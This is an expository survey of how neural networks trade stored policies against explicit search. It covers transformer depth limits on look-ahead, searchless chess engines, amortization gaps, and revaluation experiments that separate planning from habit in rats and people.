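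A later paper, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025), calculates how many layers are enough for a transformer to solve one simpler problem, graph connectivity. A graph is a set of points with links between some of them, and the task is to decide whether a path joins two given points. Thirty-two layers are enough for graphs of up to 128 points, and 80 layers are enough for up to 2.1 billion. Over that range, every two extra layers double the size of graph a transformer can handle.

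Doubling is possible because short paths join into longer ones. If each point has a record of everything within four steps, it can combine the records of those points and find everything within eight. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, applied the idea to look-ahead. Their transformer runs once for every step of a depth-first search, which follows links until it reaches a dead end, then backs up and tries another branch. Before choosing a step, it checks which branches lead to the target within a set number of steps. They proved that k layers, for k of 3 or more, can look ahead

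1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps.

A network with five layers can look 5 steps ahead, one with eight layers 33, and one with fifteen layers 4,097. The full search takes many runs of the network, but the look-ahead before each step happens within a single run.

A chess network would need more computation to look as far ahead. In Ma and Sojoudi's setting, the input lists the whole graph, and the network's internal vectors have room for every point in it. A chess network receives only one position and would have to generate the later ones itself. A path through a graph is good if it reaches the target, so the network can find two halves separately and join them. But a line of chess is good only if the opponent has no better reply at any turn, so the value of an early move depends on comparisons made further down the tree.

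*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) makes a related distinction between breadth and depth. A wide network can evaluate sibling branches in parallel because they don't depend on one another, but deeper nesting takes more layers. The paper assumes that the depth of nesting a network can handle is at most proportional to its number of layers. This seems reasonable for game trees, but Ma and Sojoudi's result means it can't hold for every kind of look-ahead.

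Engineers can also relax the limit by changing how the network runs. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) considers transformers that repeat their layers more often on longer inputs and use added blank tokens as working space. With enough repeats and blanks, they approach the full range of problems that parallel computers can solve quickly. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) adds that repeated layers match a weaker class of circuits if the precision of their numbers does not grow with the input. Chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps and reads them back, is more powerful still under standard conjectures, but it is slow because the model generates the steps one at a time.

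### How many lines fit in one pass

The number of possible continuations gives a more direct limit for chess. With about 30 legal moves in each position, there are 30⁴ = 810,000 lines four plies deep and 30⁷, or about 22 billion, seven plies deep. A network with 15 layers and 1,000 activations for each of the 64 squares in every layer computes 960,000 activations in one forward pass. That is about one activation per line at four plies but only one for every 23,000 lines at seven, so a network of this size can't be evaluating every line seven plies deep.

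The number of possible lines rules out exhaustive internal search, but the network could still search selectively. If it kept only the three most promising moves at each ply, seven plies would produce 3⁷ = 2,187 lines. Keeping two would produce 128, and a network that followed a single line would have to represent only seven moves.

A selective search has to decide which moves to keep before examining where they lead. A network can't try them all in a single pass, so it must rely on judgements stored during training. Even a full internal search in a chess network would therefore be partly amortized, as AlphaZero's explicit search is.

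A large number of lines does not imply that good play needs search, either. Fraenkel notes that nim games of moderate size have more moves than chess but a very easy winning strategy. In nim, players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and in the usual version whoever takes the last object wins. The strategy is to write the heap sizes in binary and leave an even number of ones in every column. From heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), the winning move is to take two objects from the heap of 3, which leaves 001, 100 and 101. The rule uses only the current heap sizes, so a player can follow it without search.

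Fraenkel suggests that chess might have an easy strategy that nobody has found. His result with Lichtenstein rules out an efficient strategy for every board size, but not an easy one for the 8×8 board.

### When a small policy is enough

*What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) examines which planning problems have compact policies. Relational networks take in any number of objects and the relations between them. The paper shows how to turn backward search into such a network. Backward search begins at the goal, finds an action that would achieve it, and treats whatever that action requires as new goals. The direct version of the network needs a number of layers proportional to the length of the plan, and it has to keep track of sets of subgoals that can become very large.

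Some problems allow a much smaller network. If a planner can achieve the subgoals in a fixed order without protecting many earlier results, the network needs to track only a few facts at a time. If a simple rule also picks the next subgoal from the current state, the network has no alternatives to compare. In Blocks World, for example, an agent that wants to clear block B must first clear the block on top of it, which the agent can see. The number of layers then depends on how deeply the subgoals nest. In favourable cases, this depth grows only with the logarithm of the plan's length, but in Blocks World it can grow with the height of the tower.

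No such rule is available for Sokoban in general. Pushing one box may use up space that another box needs, so the order of the pushes and the exact squares matter. Mao and colleagues conclude that fixed-size policies probably can't solve Sokoban in general.

The experiments tested the predictions about depth by training networks on problems with about ten objects or fewer and then giving them larger problems. In Assembly, the network picks three matching parts in sequence, which requires two steps of backward reasoning however many parts there are. In Logistics, it finds a route between cities, and in Blocks World, it clears one block.

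| Task and measure | Layers | 10 objects | 30 objects | 50 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly, success | 1 | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| Assembly, success | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Logistics, success | 3 | 100% | 30% | 23% |
| Logistics, success | n/5 + 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blocks World, average plan length | 3 | 2.9 | 10.2 | 15.7 |
| Blocks World, average plan length | n/10 + 3 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

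Here n is the number of objects. Two layers were enough for Assembly at every size. In Logistics, the network with three layers solved the small problems but failed on most of the larger ones, while the network whose depth grew with the problem kept solving them. Both Blocks World networks cleared the block every time, because dropping uncovered blocks onto the table at random eventually clears it. The shallower network differed only in producing longer plans, which a test that recorded only success would have missed.

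The best policy for an environment can be much more complicated than the environment itself. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) constructs an example in which the state is a number between 0 and 1. Action 0 doubles the number and drops any whole part, which shifts its binary digits one place to the left. Action 1 does the same and also adds 2⁻ᴴ, where H is the horizon, roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. The reward is approximately the first digit, so the goal is to bring as many ones as possible to the front.

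The added amount affects digit H of the next state, so the best policy checks digit H + 1 of the present state and takes action 1 if it is 0. The rule is short, but the correct action alternates over 2ᴴ⁺¹ intervals between 0 and 1, while the formula for each action's effect has at most three pieces. Dong and colleagues proved that a network with a fixed number of layers can't come close to the best reward if its width grows only polynomially with H.

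A little planning reduces what the network must store. Suppose the agent has a simple model of the environment, simulates k steps with it and then uses a stored action-value. The stored function needs only 2ᴴ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ pieces to give optimal play, so each simulated step halves the number of pieces. With H = 10, three steps of planning cut it from 2,048 to 256. The middle agent in the eight-payoff tree makes the same compromise between stored knowledge and look-ahead.

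Dong and colleagues also generated 1,000 environments at random, with at most four pieces in the formula for each action. In 8.6% of them, the best policy had more than 100 pieces. On another generated environment, a Q-learning network with 16,384 hidden units still earned less than the best possible reward after a million practice runs, but adding three steps of planning brought it close. But they found no realistic task where a large enough network couldn't represent a good policy. On several simulated robot tasks, planning helped a network learn from less data but gave no further advantage after long training. Their theorem proves that compact policies can fail badly, but it doesn't make it likely that they do in chess.

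### What networks learn compared with what they could compute

All these results concern what a network could compute with some setting of its parameters, but training may not find that setting. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested this with star-shaped graphs, which have several branches of equal length leading out from a centre. The network receives the links and a target at the end of one branch, and must name the first point on the path from the centre to the target. All the branches look alike near the centre, so the network must trace the path before it can answer. Training rewarded only the final answer and used only one branch length at a time.

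A small eight-layer transformer learned to look three steps ahead, and adding layers did not help. A sufficiently wide eight-layer transformer could look 33 steps ahead by Ma and Sojoudi's construction. The language models GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after further training on the task. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, reached seven when given a few examples, with its written reasoning switched off.

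Models trained directly on problems of six, seven or eight steps never did better than chance, but some trained on five-step problems could then handle up to eight steps. The models evidently had the capacity for the longer problems but couldn't learn the method from them. Xu and colleagues suggest that a network gets no useful signal on a long problem until it has every step right. They cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to look at least 15 steps ahead after training on a mixture of short and long problems. The maximum depth reached under one kind of training is therefore not a general limit on look-ahead.

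### The amortization gap

A learned policy will usually fall somewhat short of what fresh optimization in each situation would achieve. Researchers call this shortfall the amortization gap. In the notation that Amos uses, it is

f(ŷ(x; θ); x) − f(y⋆(x); x),

the cost of the network's answer minus the cost of the best answer for the same context. For a policy π choosing among actions in situation s, this becomes

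max over a of Q(s, a) − Q(s, π(s)),

where Q is the true value of each action if the agent plays optimally afterwards. The gap is zero whenever the policy picks a best action. Over a whole run through the eight-payoff tree, it is also zero for both agents with stored entries while the payoffs stay the same. When RLR drops to 0 and the best available payoff becomes 6, the reflex agent falls short by 6 and the middle agent by 5.

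Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, studied networks that guess the hidden causes of an image. They separated the amortization gap, which is the error from the network failing to find the best answer of the permitted form, from the approximation gap, which is the error that remains even with that answer. On handwritten digits the two gaps were about equal, at 1.34 nats for amortization and 1.43 for approximation (a nat is a unit of information). On small colour photographs, which are harder to model, amortization accounted for most of the error, at 37.47 nats compared with 14.75 for approximation. A larger network reduced the amortization gap on pictures of clothing from 4.22 to 3.09 nats.

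More computation at run time can also reduce the gap. *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (2020) compared one-step policies with policies that refine their output over several rounds in simulated control tasks. The iterative policies had smaller gaps on average, and running them for five more rounds than in training reduced the gaps further. The measurements relied on learned action-values, which may be biased.

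In some cases no network can close the gap. *Amortized Variational Inference* (2023) gives an example in which the right answer for one data point depends partly on the point before it. Even a fairly large network failed when given only the current point, while a small network given both succeeded. If a policy plays worse than a search program, the size of the gap alone isn't enough to tell whether the network was too small, training missed a better solution, or the network never received the information it needed.

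## Distillation experiments and the strength lost without search

Chess makes the amortization gap easy to measure, because a network can play against the search program whose evaluations it was trained on. In the best-known experiment, Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million Lichess games, labelled about 530 million positions and 15.3 billion moves with Stockfish, and trained transformers of 9, 136 and 270 million parameters on the labels. The main networks predict action-values, so the system scores every legal move once per turn but does not examine the opponent's replies.

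The networks played a tournament with 400 games between each pair of players, played blitz games on Lichess, and attempted 10,000 puzzles in which every move of the solution had to be right. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data. The tournament also included AlphaZero and Leela, each in three versions: with the policy output alone, with the value output applied once for every legal move, and with a tree search of 400 simulations.

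If two ratings differ by D points, the Elo formula gives the weaker player an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. The last column of the table applies this formula to each searchless player against its searching counterpart, which for the transformer is the version of Stockfish that labelled its data.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved | Expected score against counterpart |
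|---|---|---|---|
| 270M transformer | 2299 | 95.4% | 8.5% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% | |
| Leela, policy only | 2292 | 88.6% | 3.7% |
| Leela, value only | 2418 | 95.9% | 7.4% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% | |
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1777 | 56.1% | 1.8% |
| AlphaZero, value only | 1992 | 82.0% | 6.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% | |

The largest transformer is rated 412 Elo points below its teacher, Stockfish, so it should score about 8.5 points in 100 games against it. On puzzles, the network fails 23 times as often as Stockfish, although their results look much closer than their ratings. Larger networks played better, but the gains shrank. The 9M network rated 2025 and the 136M network 2259, and doubling the parameters from there added only 40 points. Ruoss and colleagues leave open whether even larger networks would close the gap.

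Leela and AlphaZero give a cleaner comparison, because the same trained network plays with and without search. Search adds 566 points to Leela's policy and 693 to AlphaZero's. Scoring every legal move with the value network, without search, recovers between a fifth and a third of that gain. This doesn't necessarily save time, though. Leela's value-only version took 117 milliseconds per move, as long as the full 400-simulation search, because it scored the moves one at a time.

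On Lichess, the largest transformer reached a rating of 2895 against humans but only 2299 against bots. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap. Humans tend to resign lost positions, so the network doesn't have to finish the game. Humans and bots rarely play each other, so their ratings may not share a scale. Bots may also punish tactical mistakes more reliably. Strong players who reviewed the games described an aggressive style with frequent sacrifices, which works well against people. They traced most of the losses against bots to a single tactical blunder in each game.

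### Missing inputs, missing labels and missing search

Some of the network's weaknesses have little to do with search. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network's input contains only the current position and almost no history. It can't detect that a repetition is coming, and a search program with the same input would have the same problem. Ruoss and colleagues had the program check whether a move would complete a repetition and, if so, set that move's value to 50%. This check covers only one move ahead, so an opponent can still force a repetition. To avoid that, the system would need both the history and some look-ahead.

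The network also failed to finish games it was winning. In one position, the 9M transformer could have forced checkmate in three moves with a knight check, but it gave a different knight check that led to mate in five. Its training labels gave both moves a 100% chance of winning, so they did not favor the faster mate. The network also keeps no record of the plan behind its previous move, so it can switch between winning plans until it makes a mistake. The patch for this is to play whichever of the network's top five moves Stockfish ranks highest, provided that all five score above 99% and Stockfish confirms this. The finished player therefore uses a little search in positions it has already won.

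Braun had a similar failure in a system that did search. An early version left the ends of very long games out of the main training targets and searched them only lightly, to keep noisy endgame positions from dominating the training data. The system then often failed to convert winning positions, and in the worst period about 30% of its games reached the length limit. The unreliable labels from those unfinished games made the next networks worse. Conversion recovered after he restored fully searched endgames, but he changed several other settings at about the same time, so the effect of each change can't be separated.

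Tactical blunders are more plausible examples of strength lost without search. In one loss, the large transformer, playing Black, took a pawn on h3 with its bishop. White pushed a pawn to g4, which opened a line for the queen, and captured the bishop on the next move. A four-ply search would have revealed the loss of the bishop. But a network with a more accurate value estimate would have avoided the bishop move without searching.

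### Depth, targets and the teacher's thinking time

If a transformer runs something like a search across its layers, adding layers should let it search deeper. Ruoss and colleagues tested this with small networks trained on one million games. They kept the number of parameters fixed, so the deeper networks were narrower.

| Layers | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move |
|---|---|---|
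| 2 | 54.7% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 40.5% | 44.3% |
| 8 | 79.5% | 60.7% |
| 16 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| 32 | 79.5% | 61.2% |

Ruoss and colleagues conclude that depth matters up to about 16 layers. The large jump between 4 and 8 layers is clear, but the last three puzzle scores may not reflect real differences, because the test used only 1,000 puzzles and has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points either way. The four-layer network did worse than the two-layer one on both measures. The paper doesn't explain this, and a bad training run seems more likely than a real effect of depth. The levelling-off is weak evidence against a search that deepens with every layer, because the loss of width may have offset a benefit from the extra layers, or the networks may never have learned to use them.

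Other experiments changed what the network learned from. With labels from the same number of games, the action-value network was 492 Elo stronger than the behavioural-cloning network, which learned only Stockfish's best move, and the state-value network was 257 Elo stronger. Much of the action-value network's advantage came from having about 30 times as many labels. When each network trained on 40 million examples, the two value networks were nearly equal, and both were about 250 Elo stronger than the behavioural-cloning network. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that most of this remaining gap would disappear if the behavioural-cloning network learned from a full distribution over moves instead of the single best one. The value networks also benefited from scoring every legal move when they played.

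Giving the teacher more search time did not help. Students trained on labels from searches of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 seconds solved 84.0%, 85.4%, 84.3% and 83.3% of the puzzles. At this size, the students evidently couldn't learn what the extra search found. A larger network might benefit from the better labels.

### Searchless engines since 2024

The strongest searchless results now come from Leela's transformers. Monroe and Chalmers described an early version of the design, called Chessformer, in 2024. It treats each square as a separate input and learns which squares are relevant to each other in a given position, so a rook's square, for example, can use information from squares a rook's move away.

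Monroe and colleagues compared a 191M-parameter Chessformer with the networks from the earlier experiment, on a rating scale that fixes the 270M transformer at 2299. The Chessformer's policy reached 2374, 75 points above the older network, and used 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move instead of 427 billion. Scoring every legal move raised the Chessformer's rating to 2466 and its puzzle accuracy from 93.5% to 97.2%. In small test networks, the new encoding of the relations between squares added 83 Elo by itself. An architecture poorly suited to chess can therefore cause part of the weakness of networks that play without search.

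The better network also improves play with search, so progress in searchless play need not shrink the gap between the two. Inside the full Leela engine, it added more than 100 Elo over an older convolutional network at each of three time controls. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes a computer chess rating list from April 2026 that puts the full Leela engine at 3444 and Stockfish at 3652. Those ratings come from a different pool of players, so they can't be compared directly with the searchless ratings.

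Miłosz and colleagues also list two systems from 2025 that replace tree search with a small fixed procedure. One moves through a learned map of position values. The other, DiffuSearch, builds an implicit search into a diffusion model, which produces its output by repeated refinement. They consider Leela's Chessformer the strongest of the group in games between engines.

The researchers then tried to improve the network for play without search. The visit counts it had learned from are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that can't check its choice, and a searchless player reaches different positions from the searching players in the training games. So they trained the network for 2,000 steps on searchless games against itself, rewarding it for results and penalizing it for dropping moves that the original network rated highly. The best version gained about 17 Elo, with a margin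 of 8, and they warn that picking the best of many versions inflates the figure. Correcting for the mismatch closed very little of the gap between play with and without search, at least in a short run.

The gains came almost entirely from positions where the original network had come close to choosing the right move. The right move was its second choice in 71% of the positions it got wrong, and training corrected its choice in 29% of those second-choice cases. Training corrected none of the 390 positions where the network had given the right move a probability below 5%.

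Success also fell steeply with the length of the solution. The original network solved 99.9% of mates in one, 98.8% of mates in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. Longer mates require more correct moves in a row, which explains only part of the drop. If the position after the first move of a mate in five is about as hard as an ordinary mate in four, the network finds that first move about 75% of the time (0.58 divided by 0.77). The same calculation gives 94% for a mate in three. Either look-ahead that weakens with distance or reflexes that work best when the mating pattern is nearly on the board would produce this decline.

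Puzzles are an unreliable guide to strength. As a control, Miłosz and colleagues trained the same network directly on puzzle solutions. Its score on new puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but it became much worse at whole games, losing 258 Elo. An experimenter who looked only at puzzles would have concluded that the network had absorbed more of what search provides.

### Trading training for search

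Engineers can make a game-playing program stronger with more training or more search. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much search additional training can replace. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. He then tested a selection of the 9×9 snapshots with 1 to 512 search nodes per move. For each tenfold increase in training compute, a player needed only about one-fifteenth of the compute per move to be equally strong. This relationship held down to a single search node, where the network plays alone.

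At that rate, a player needs about 200 times as much training to make up for a 512-fold cut in compute per move. Whether the extra training is worthwhile depends on how often the player will be used. Suppose the original training used as much compute as a million searched moves. Ten times as much training would use the compute of nine million more such moves and save fourteen-fifteenths of the compute for each later search, so it would reduce total compute after about 9.6 million moves.

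Jones had expected a given gain in strength to take much less computation during play than in training, and was surprised that one could replace the other at a nearly even rate. His explanation is that a search has to solve only the current position, while training has to improve the network over every position it might meet. He also found that strength grew smoothly with compute, with no jump that might mark the discovery of a key insight.

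Hex on a 9×9 board is small enough for his best agents to match a perfect player, so the exchange rate may not carry over to chess. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found strength grew similarly with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but these games are also simpler than chess.

Braun rated a single chess network of 6.3 million parameters against Stockfish 13, on a scale specific to that test. The network scored 1,658 with no search, 2,456 with 100 search visits per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. The searches used to train it had a few hundred visits per move, so a policy that had fully learned their results should have played between the 100-visit and 1,000-visit levels. Without search, the network played about 800 points below the 100-visit level.

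He also distilled this network into one with less than a tenth of its parameters. The small network was weaker, but with 100,000 searches per move it rated 2,873, about the same as the large one with 1,000 searches.

### How much planning an agent needs when it acts

Outside board games, search often matters more in training than in use. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) studied MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns a model of its environment and uses it to search. They removed search from different parts of the system on eight tasks, including Atari games, robot control, Sokoban and Go on a 9×9 board. They scaled scores so that a random policy gets 0% and the full system gets 100%.

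| Where the system uses tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one-step look-ahead for training targets) | 46.7% |
| To choose actions in training | 66.7% |
| To compute training targets | 68.5% |
| For both | 90.3% |
| For both, and to choose actions after training | 100% |

An agent that searched only in training kept about 90% of the full score. Search after training gave a strong benefit in just two tasks, Go and Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum). Shallow search was often enough for training too, with trees only two steps deep producing reasonable policies even in Sokoban and Go.

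More search could also hurt performance. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the usual search with one that tried every action in turn, scores fell sharply. In Sokoban, trying each of the five actions once and taking the one with the highest value worked much worse than following the policy. They attribute this to unreliable value estimates for actions the policy rarely takes. In chess, scoring every move made Leela, AlphaZero and the Chessformer stronger, so the benefit of even one step of look-ahead depends on how accurate the value estimates are.

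*How Much Planning Is Enough?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined how much run-time planning is needed in systems that plan robot movements from camera images. The planner proposes many sequences of actions, predicts their results with a learned model, and refines the best ones. For each model and task, Li and colleagues looked for a smaller number of proposals that kept success within a set tolerance of the full planner's. This number ranged from 3.3% to 80% of the usual number.

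On Reacher, an arm-control task, LeWM needed 80% of its usual planning budget. INTACT, which starts from a learned mapping of goals to actions, needed 3.3%, and it succeeded in every trial with this small budget but in 85% of trials with the full one. The budgets aren't strictly comparable between models, but the result suggests that a system needs less planning if it has already learned good first guesses. On another task, the reduced and full planners both had a 96% success rate but produced visibly different movements, so equal success doesn't mean that the reduced planner makes the same choices as the full one.

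The useful amount of planning also changes from moment to moment. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) built agents for games that carry on while the agent thinks. A small network called a gate sets how long a tree search runs, and in Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake the planner's policy network supplies quick moves in the meantime. The gate beat every fixed amount of search in all five games tested. In Tetris it scored 45.6, against 27.6 for the best fixed setting, and the agent moved at once when the board was nearly empty and planned for longer when it was crowded.

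This gives a practical reason to combine reflexes with occasional planning. But the planner in these agents is a separate program, so their success isn't evidence that a single trained network combines the two in the same way.

### What a strength gap measures

A strength gap depends on the search used for comparison. Without search, Braun's network is 798 points weaker than it is with 100 searches per move and 1,593 points weaker than it is with 100,000, although its parameters are the same throughout. The gap estimates how much of the search's benefit the network did not learn, but it also includes losses from missing inputs, poor labels and an unsuitable architecture. Separating these causes requires changing one at a time, as Ruoss and colleagues did when they gave all three training targets the same number of examples.

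You can't tell from the size of the gap how a network chooses its moves. Leela's networks play hundreds of rating points worse without search, yet Cruz found look-ahead inside one of them. So a network can look ahead and still have a large gap, perhaps because its look-ahead is too short or works in too few positions. A small gap doesn't prove that a network searches internally, either. The Blocksworld network did just as well without search, perhaps because a simple procedure was enough.

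A network can even lose strength by discarding the right move after finding it, as Leela's did in the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues identified. An external search might have recovered the win, but the points lost without search would not show whether the network had looked ahead.

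## Behavioural tests in which the goal, the rules or the position changes

Planning and habit often lead to the same choices, so psychologists developed the revaluation test to tell them apart in rats and people. Researchers train a subject on a task, change a reward or the consequence of an action, and watch what the subject does before it can learn anything new from repeating the task. A planner that knows about the change adjusts at once because it recalculates the value of each action, while a subject that relies on stored values or responses carries on as before. Researchers use similar logic when they test a trained neural network on unfamiliar positions or new rules.

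### Devaluation in rats

The classic test is outcome devaluation. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a typical design. An animal learns to press one lever for food pellets of one flavour and a second lever for pellets of another flavour. The experimenter then pairs one flavour with illness, away from the levers. When the animal returns to the levers, neither delivers food, and the experimenter counts how often it presses each.

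The levers must deliver no pellets during the test, because otherwise the animal could taste the bad flavour again and learn by trial and error to avoid the lever that produced it. The second lever is a control, since illness might put the animal off pressing in general. The animal can avoid just one lever only if it knows which lever produces which flavour.

Animals usually pass this test early in training. After long training under suitable conditions, they fail it and press for the spoiled flavour as readily as for the other. *Hierarchical Action Control* describes the usual explanation, which is that a rat's first presses depend on a learned link between the action and its outcome. Practice gradually strengthens a direct link between the situation and the response, until that link takes over. Practice thus moves the rat from something like the searcher in the eight-payoff tree towards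 the reflex agent.

### The two-step task

A devaluation experiment applies its change only once, but the task in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) repeats the test on every trial. A person chooses between two options, A and B. Option A usually leads to state a and option B to state b, but on 30% of trials the person ends up in the other state. Each state then offers two further options, each with its own chance of paying money. These chances drift slowly, so people have to keep learning.

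The informative trials are those in which an unusual transition leads to a reward. Suppose a person chooses A, lands in state b and wins. Someone who repeats whatever was rewarded will choose A again. A planner now values state b more and knows that B leads there more often. If the win raises the estimated value of state b by 0.10, the value of A rises by 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03 and the value of B by 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.07. The planner therefore becomes more likely to switch to B.

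Seventeen people each did 201 trials, and their choices showed both patterns. Rewards made people more likely to repeat their first choice, as habit predicts, but the effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as planning predicts. Daw and colleagues fitted a model that mixes the two strategies, and the median weight was 61% on stored values and 39% on planning, with large differences between people. Brain scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum, a region that researchers had linked to learning from stored values alone, reflected both kinds of value. The planning signal there was stronger in people whose choices showed more planning.

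Daw and colleagues took this as evidence against a wholly separate habit system. But a person whose choices fit a weighted average of two strategies might be running both in parallel, or using stored values inside a plan.

### Habits that look like plans

The two-step task gives people little reason to plan. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a planner with the best settings won a reward on 55.7% of trials, a simple habit learner on 55.8%, and random choices on 50%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found in simulation that planning does not improve performance on the task. People still follow the instructions throughout, but animals tend to use easier strategies when extra effort doesn't earn more reward.

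Akam and colleagues therefore studied a simpler version. Common transitions happen 80% of the time, each second-step state has only one option, and one state gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.2 until the probabilities swap. Planning now has an advantage, earning rewards on 64.9% of trials against 59.4% for the simple habit learner. But the change also makes it easier to mistake habitual behaviour for planning.

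One strategy needs only four stored rules:

- after a reward in state a, choose A;
- after a reward in state b, choose B;
- after no reward in state a, choose B;
- after no reward in state b, choose A.

An agent can learn these rules by trial and error without knowing where A and B lead. When it chooses A, lands in state b and wins, it switches to B next time, as a planner would. Akam and colleagues could still distinguish this agent from a planner because its choices depend only on the previous trial, while a planner's depend on many earlier trials.

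A more sophisticated agent keeps a running estimate of which state is currently better and has a stored response to each possibility. It never works out the consequences of its actions when it chooses, yet it earned about as many rewards as the planner, and its choices depended on earlier trials in much the same way. Akam and colleagues could tell the two agents apart only by fitting a detailed model of each to the data and checking which fitted better.

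Even the simplest habit learner can appear to plan in the simpler task if researchers only check how often it repeats its last choice. When it strongly prefers one option, that option is usually correct, and correct choices lead more often to the combinations of transition and reward after which a planner would repeat its choice. The habit learner also repeats its choice, but only because it already preferred that option. Adding a term to the statistical analysis for whether the last choice was correct removes the effect.

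A better remedy is to change the task. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version in which the transitions sometimes reverse, so that A begins to lead mostly to state b. The rule "after a reward in state a, choose A" is then right only half the time over the long run, but a planner that tracks the transitions can still work out the better choice.

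The same difficulty arises in tests of neural networks. A network trained on many versions of a task may have learned a response to each one, so a quick adjustment to a familiar change is weak evidence of how it chooses. A test can provide evidence of planning only if the network could not have learned to handle the change by rote.

### Stored predictions of future states

A subject can even adjust at once to a distant change in reward without simulating the steps that lead there. It can do so with a successor representation, a table of the future states that it expects to visit. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* gives the definition, which goes back to work by Peter Dayan. For an agent that starts in state s and follows its usual policy, the entry for a later state s′ is

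M(s, s′) = E[Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s′)],

where the sum runs over time steps t and 1(sₜ = s′) equals 1 when the agent is in s′ at step t and 0 otherwise. Each entry is thus the expected number of visits to s′, with later visits discounted. If R(s′) is the reward the agent expects in s′, the value of its present state is

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′),

summed over all the states s′.

Suppose state A leads to B and B leads to C, where the agent receives a reward of 10. With γ = 0.9, the table entry M(A, C) is 0.81, so the value of A is 8.1. If the agent learns that the reward at C has dropped to 1, it can update the value of A to 0.81 with a single multiplication, even though the change is two steps away. But if B starts to lead somewhere else, the table still predicts a visit to C, and the value of A stays wrong until the agent has gone through the whole sequence again.

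In the eight-payoff tree, such an agent stores that going left usually ends at LLR and going right usually ends at RLR. When the payoff of RLR drops from 9 to 0, it compares 5 with 0, goes left and collects 5. That is more than the middle agent's 1 but less than the searcher's 6. This agent misses the 6 at RRR because its usual path never ends there. If the payoff of LLL rises to 20 instead, the agent misses it for the same reason and still goes right.

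Researchers can therefore look for stored predictions by comparing how people respond to a change in rewards and to a change in transitions. Fifty-eight people played 20 short games of this type. They first watched sequences of three states and learned which starting state led to the larger reward. Next, they saw only the second half of each sequence, after the researchers had swapped the final rewards, swapped the paths to them, or changed nothing. Finally, they said which starting state they now preferred. Both swaps reversed which starting state was better, so a full planner should have handled them equally well, while an agent with only stored values should have failed on both.

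People adjusted to swaps in both rewards and paths, but they adjusted more when the rewards changed and took longer to answer when the paths changed. People using only a successor representation would not have adjusted to the new paths, so the best explanation was that they combined stored predictions with some fresh planning.

*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates some rival explanations, including a planner that learns about new rewards three times as fast as about new paths. This planner would also adjust better to new rewards, but a change like the rise in LLL can help distinguish it from an agent with stored predictions. The change alters only a reward, so the planner should handle it as well as any other, while the agent with stored predictions should miss it because the reward lies off its usual path.

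The successor representation falls between a reflex and look-ahead. It contains information about specific future states, which the agent retrieves from memory instead of working out. So when a system adjusts quickly to a new reward, this is evidence that it has some information about consequences, but only weak evidence that it searches.

### Planning a few steps, then relying on habit

Sezener and colleagues' model of "plan-until-habit" choice built on an earlier experiment with people. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, pointed out that a two-step task can show only full planning or pure habit, since it leaves no room to plan part of the way, so they added a third step. People made two choices in a row, each with a 70% chance of its usual result, and arrived at one of four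 final states. Only one of these states held a reward at any time, and the reward moved about every five trials.

A full planner simulates both choices. A plan-until-habit agent simulates only the first and then relies on the stored value of the state it expects to reach. A pure habit agent simulates nothing. The three agents respond differently to a rewarded trial.

| Transitions on the rewarded trial | Full planner | Plan-until-habit | Pure habit |
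|---|---|---|---|
| Common, then common | Repeats its first choice | Repeats | Repeats |
| Common, then rare | Switches | Repeats | Repeats |
| Rare, then common | Switches | Switches | Repeats |
| Rare, then rare | Repeats | Switches | Repeats |

The full planner aims for the final state that held the reward. After two rare transitions it repeats its first choice, because the two cancel out and that choice is still the best way back. The plan-until-habit agent aims only for the middle state it passed through, so it switches whenever the first transition was rare, whether the second was common or rare.

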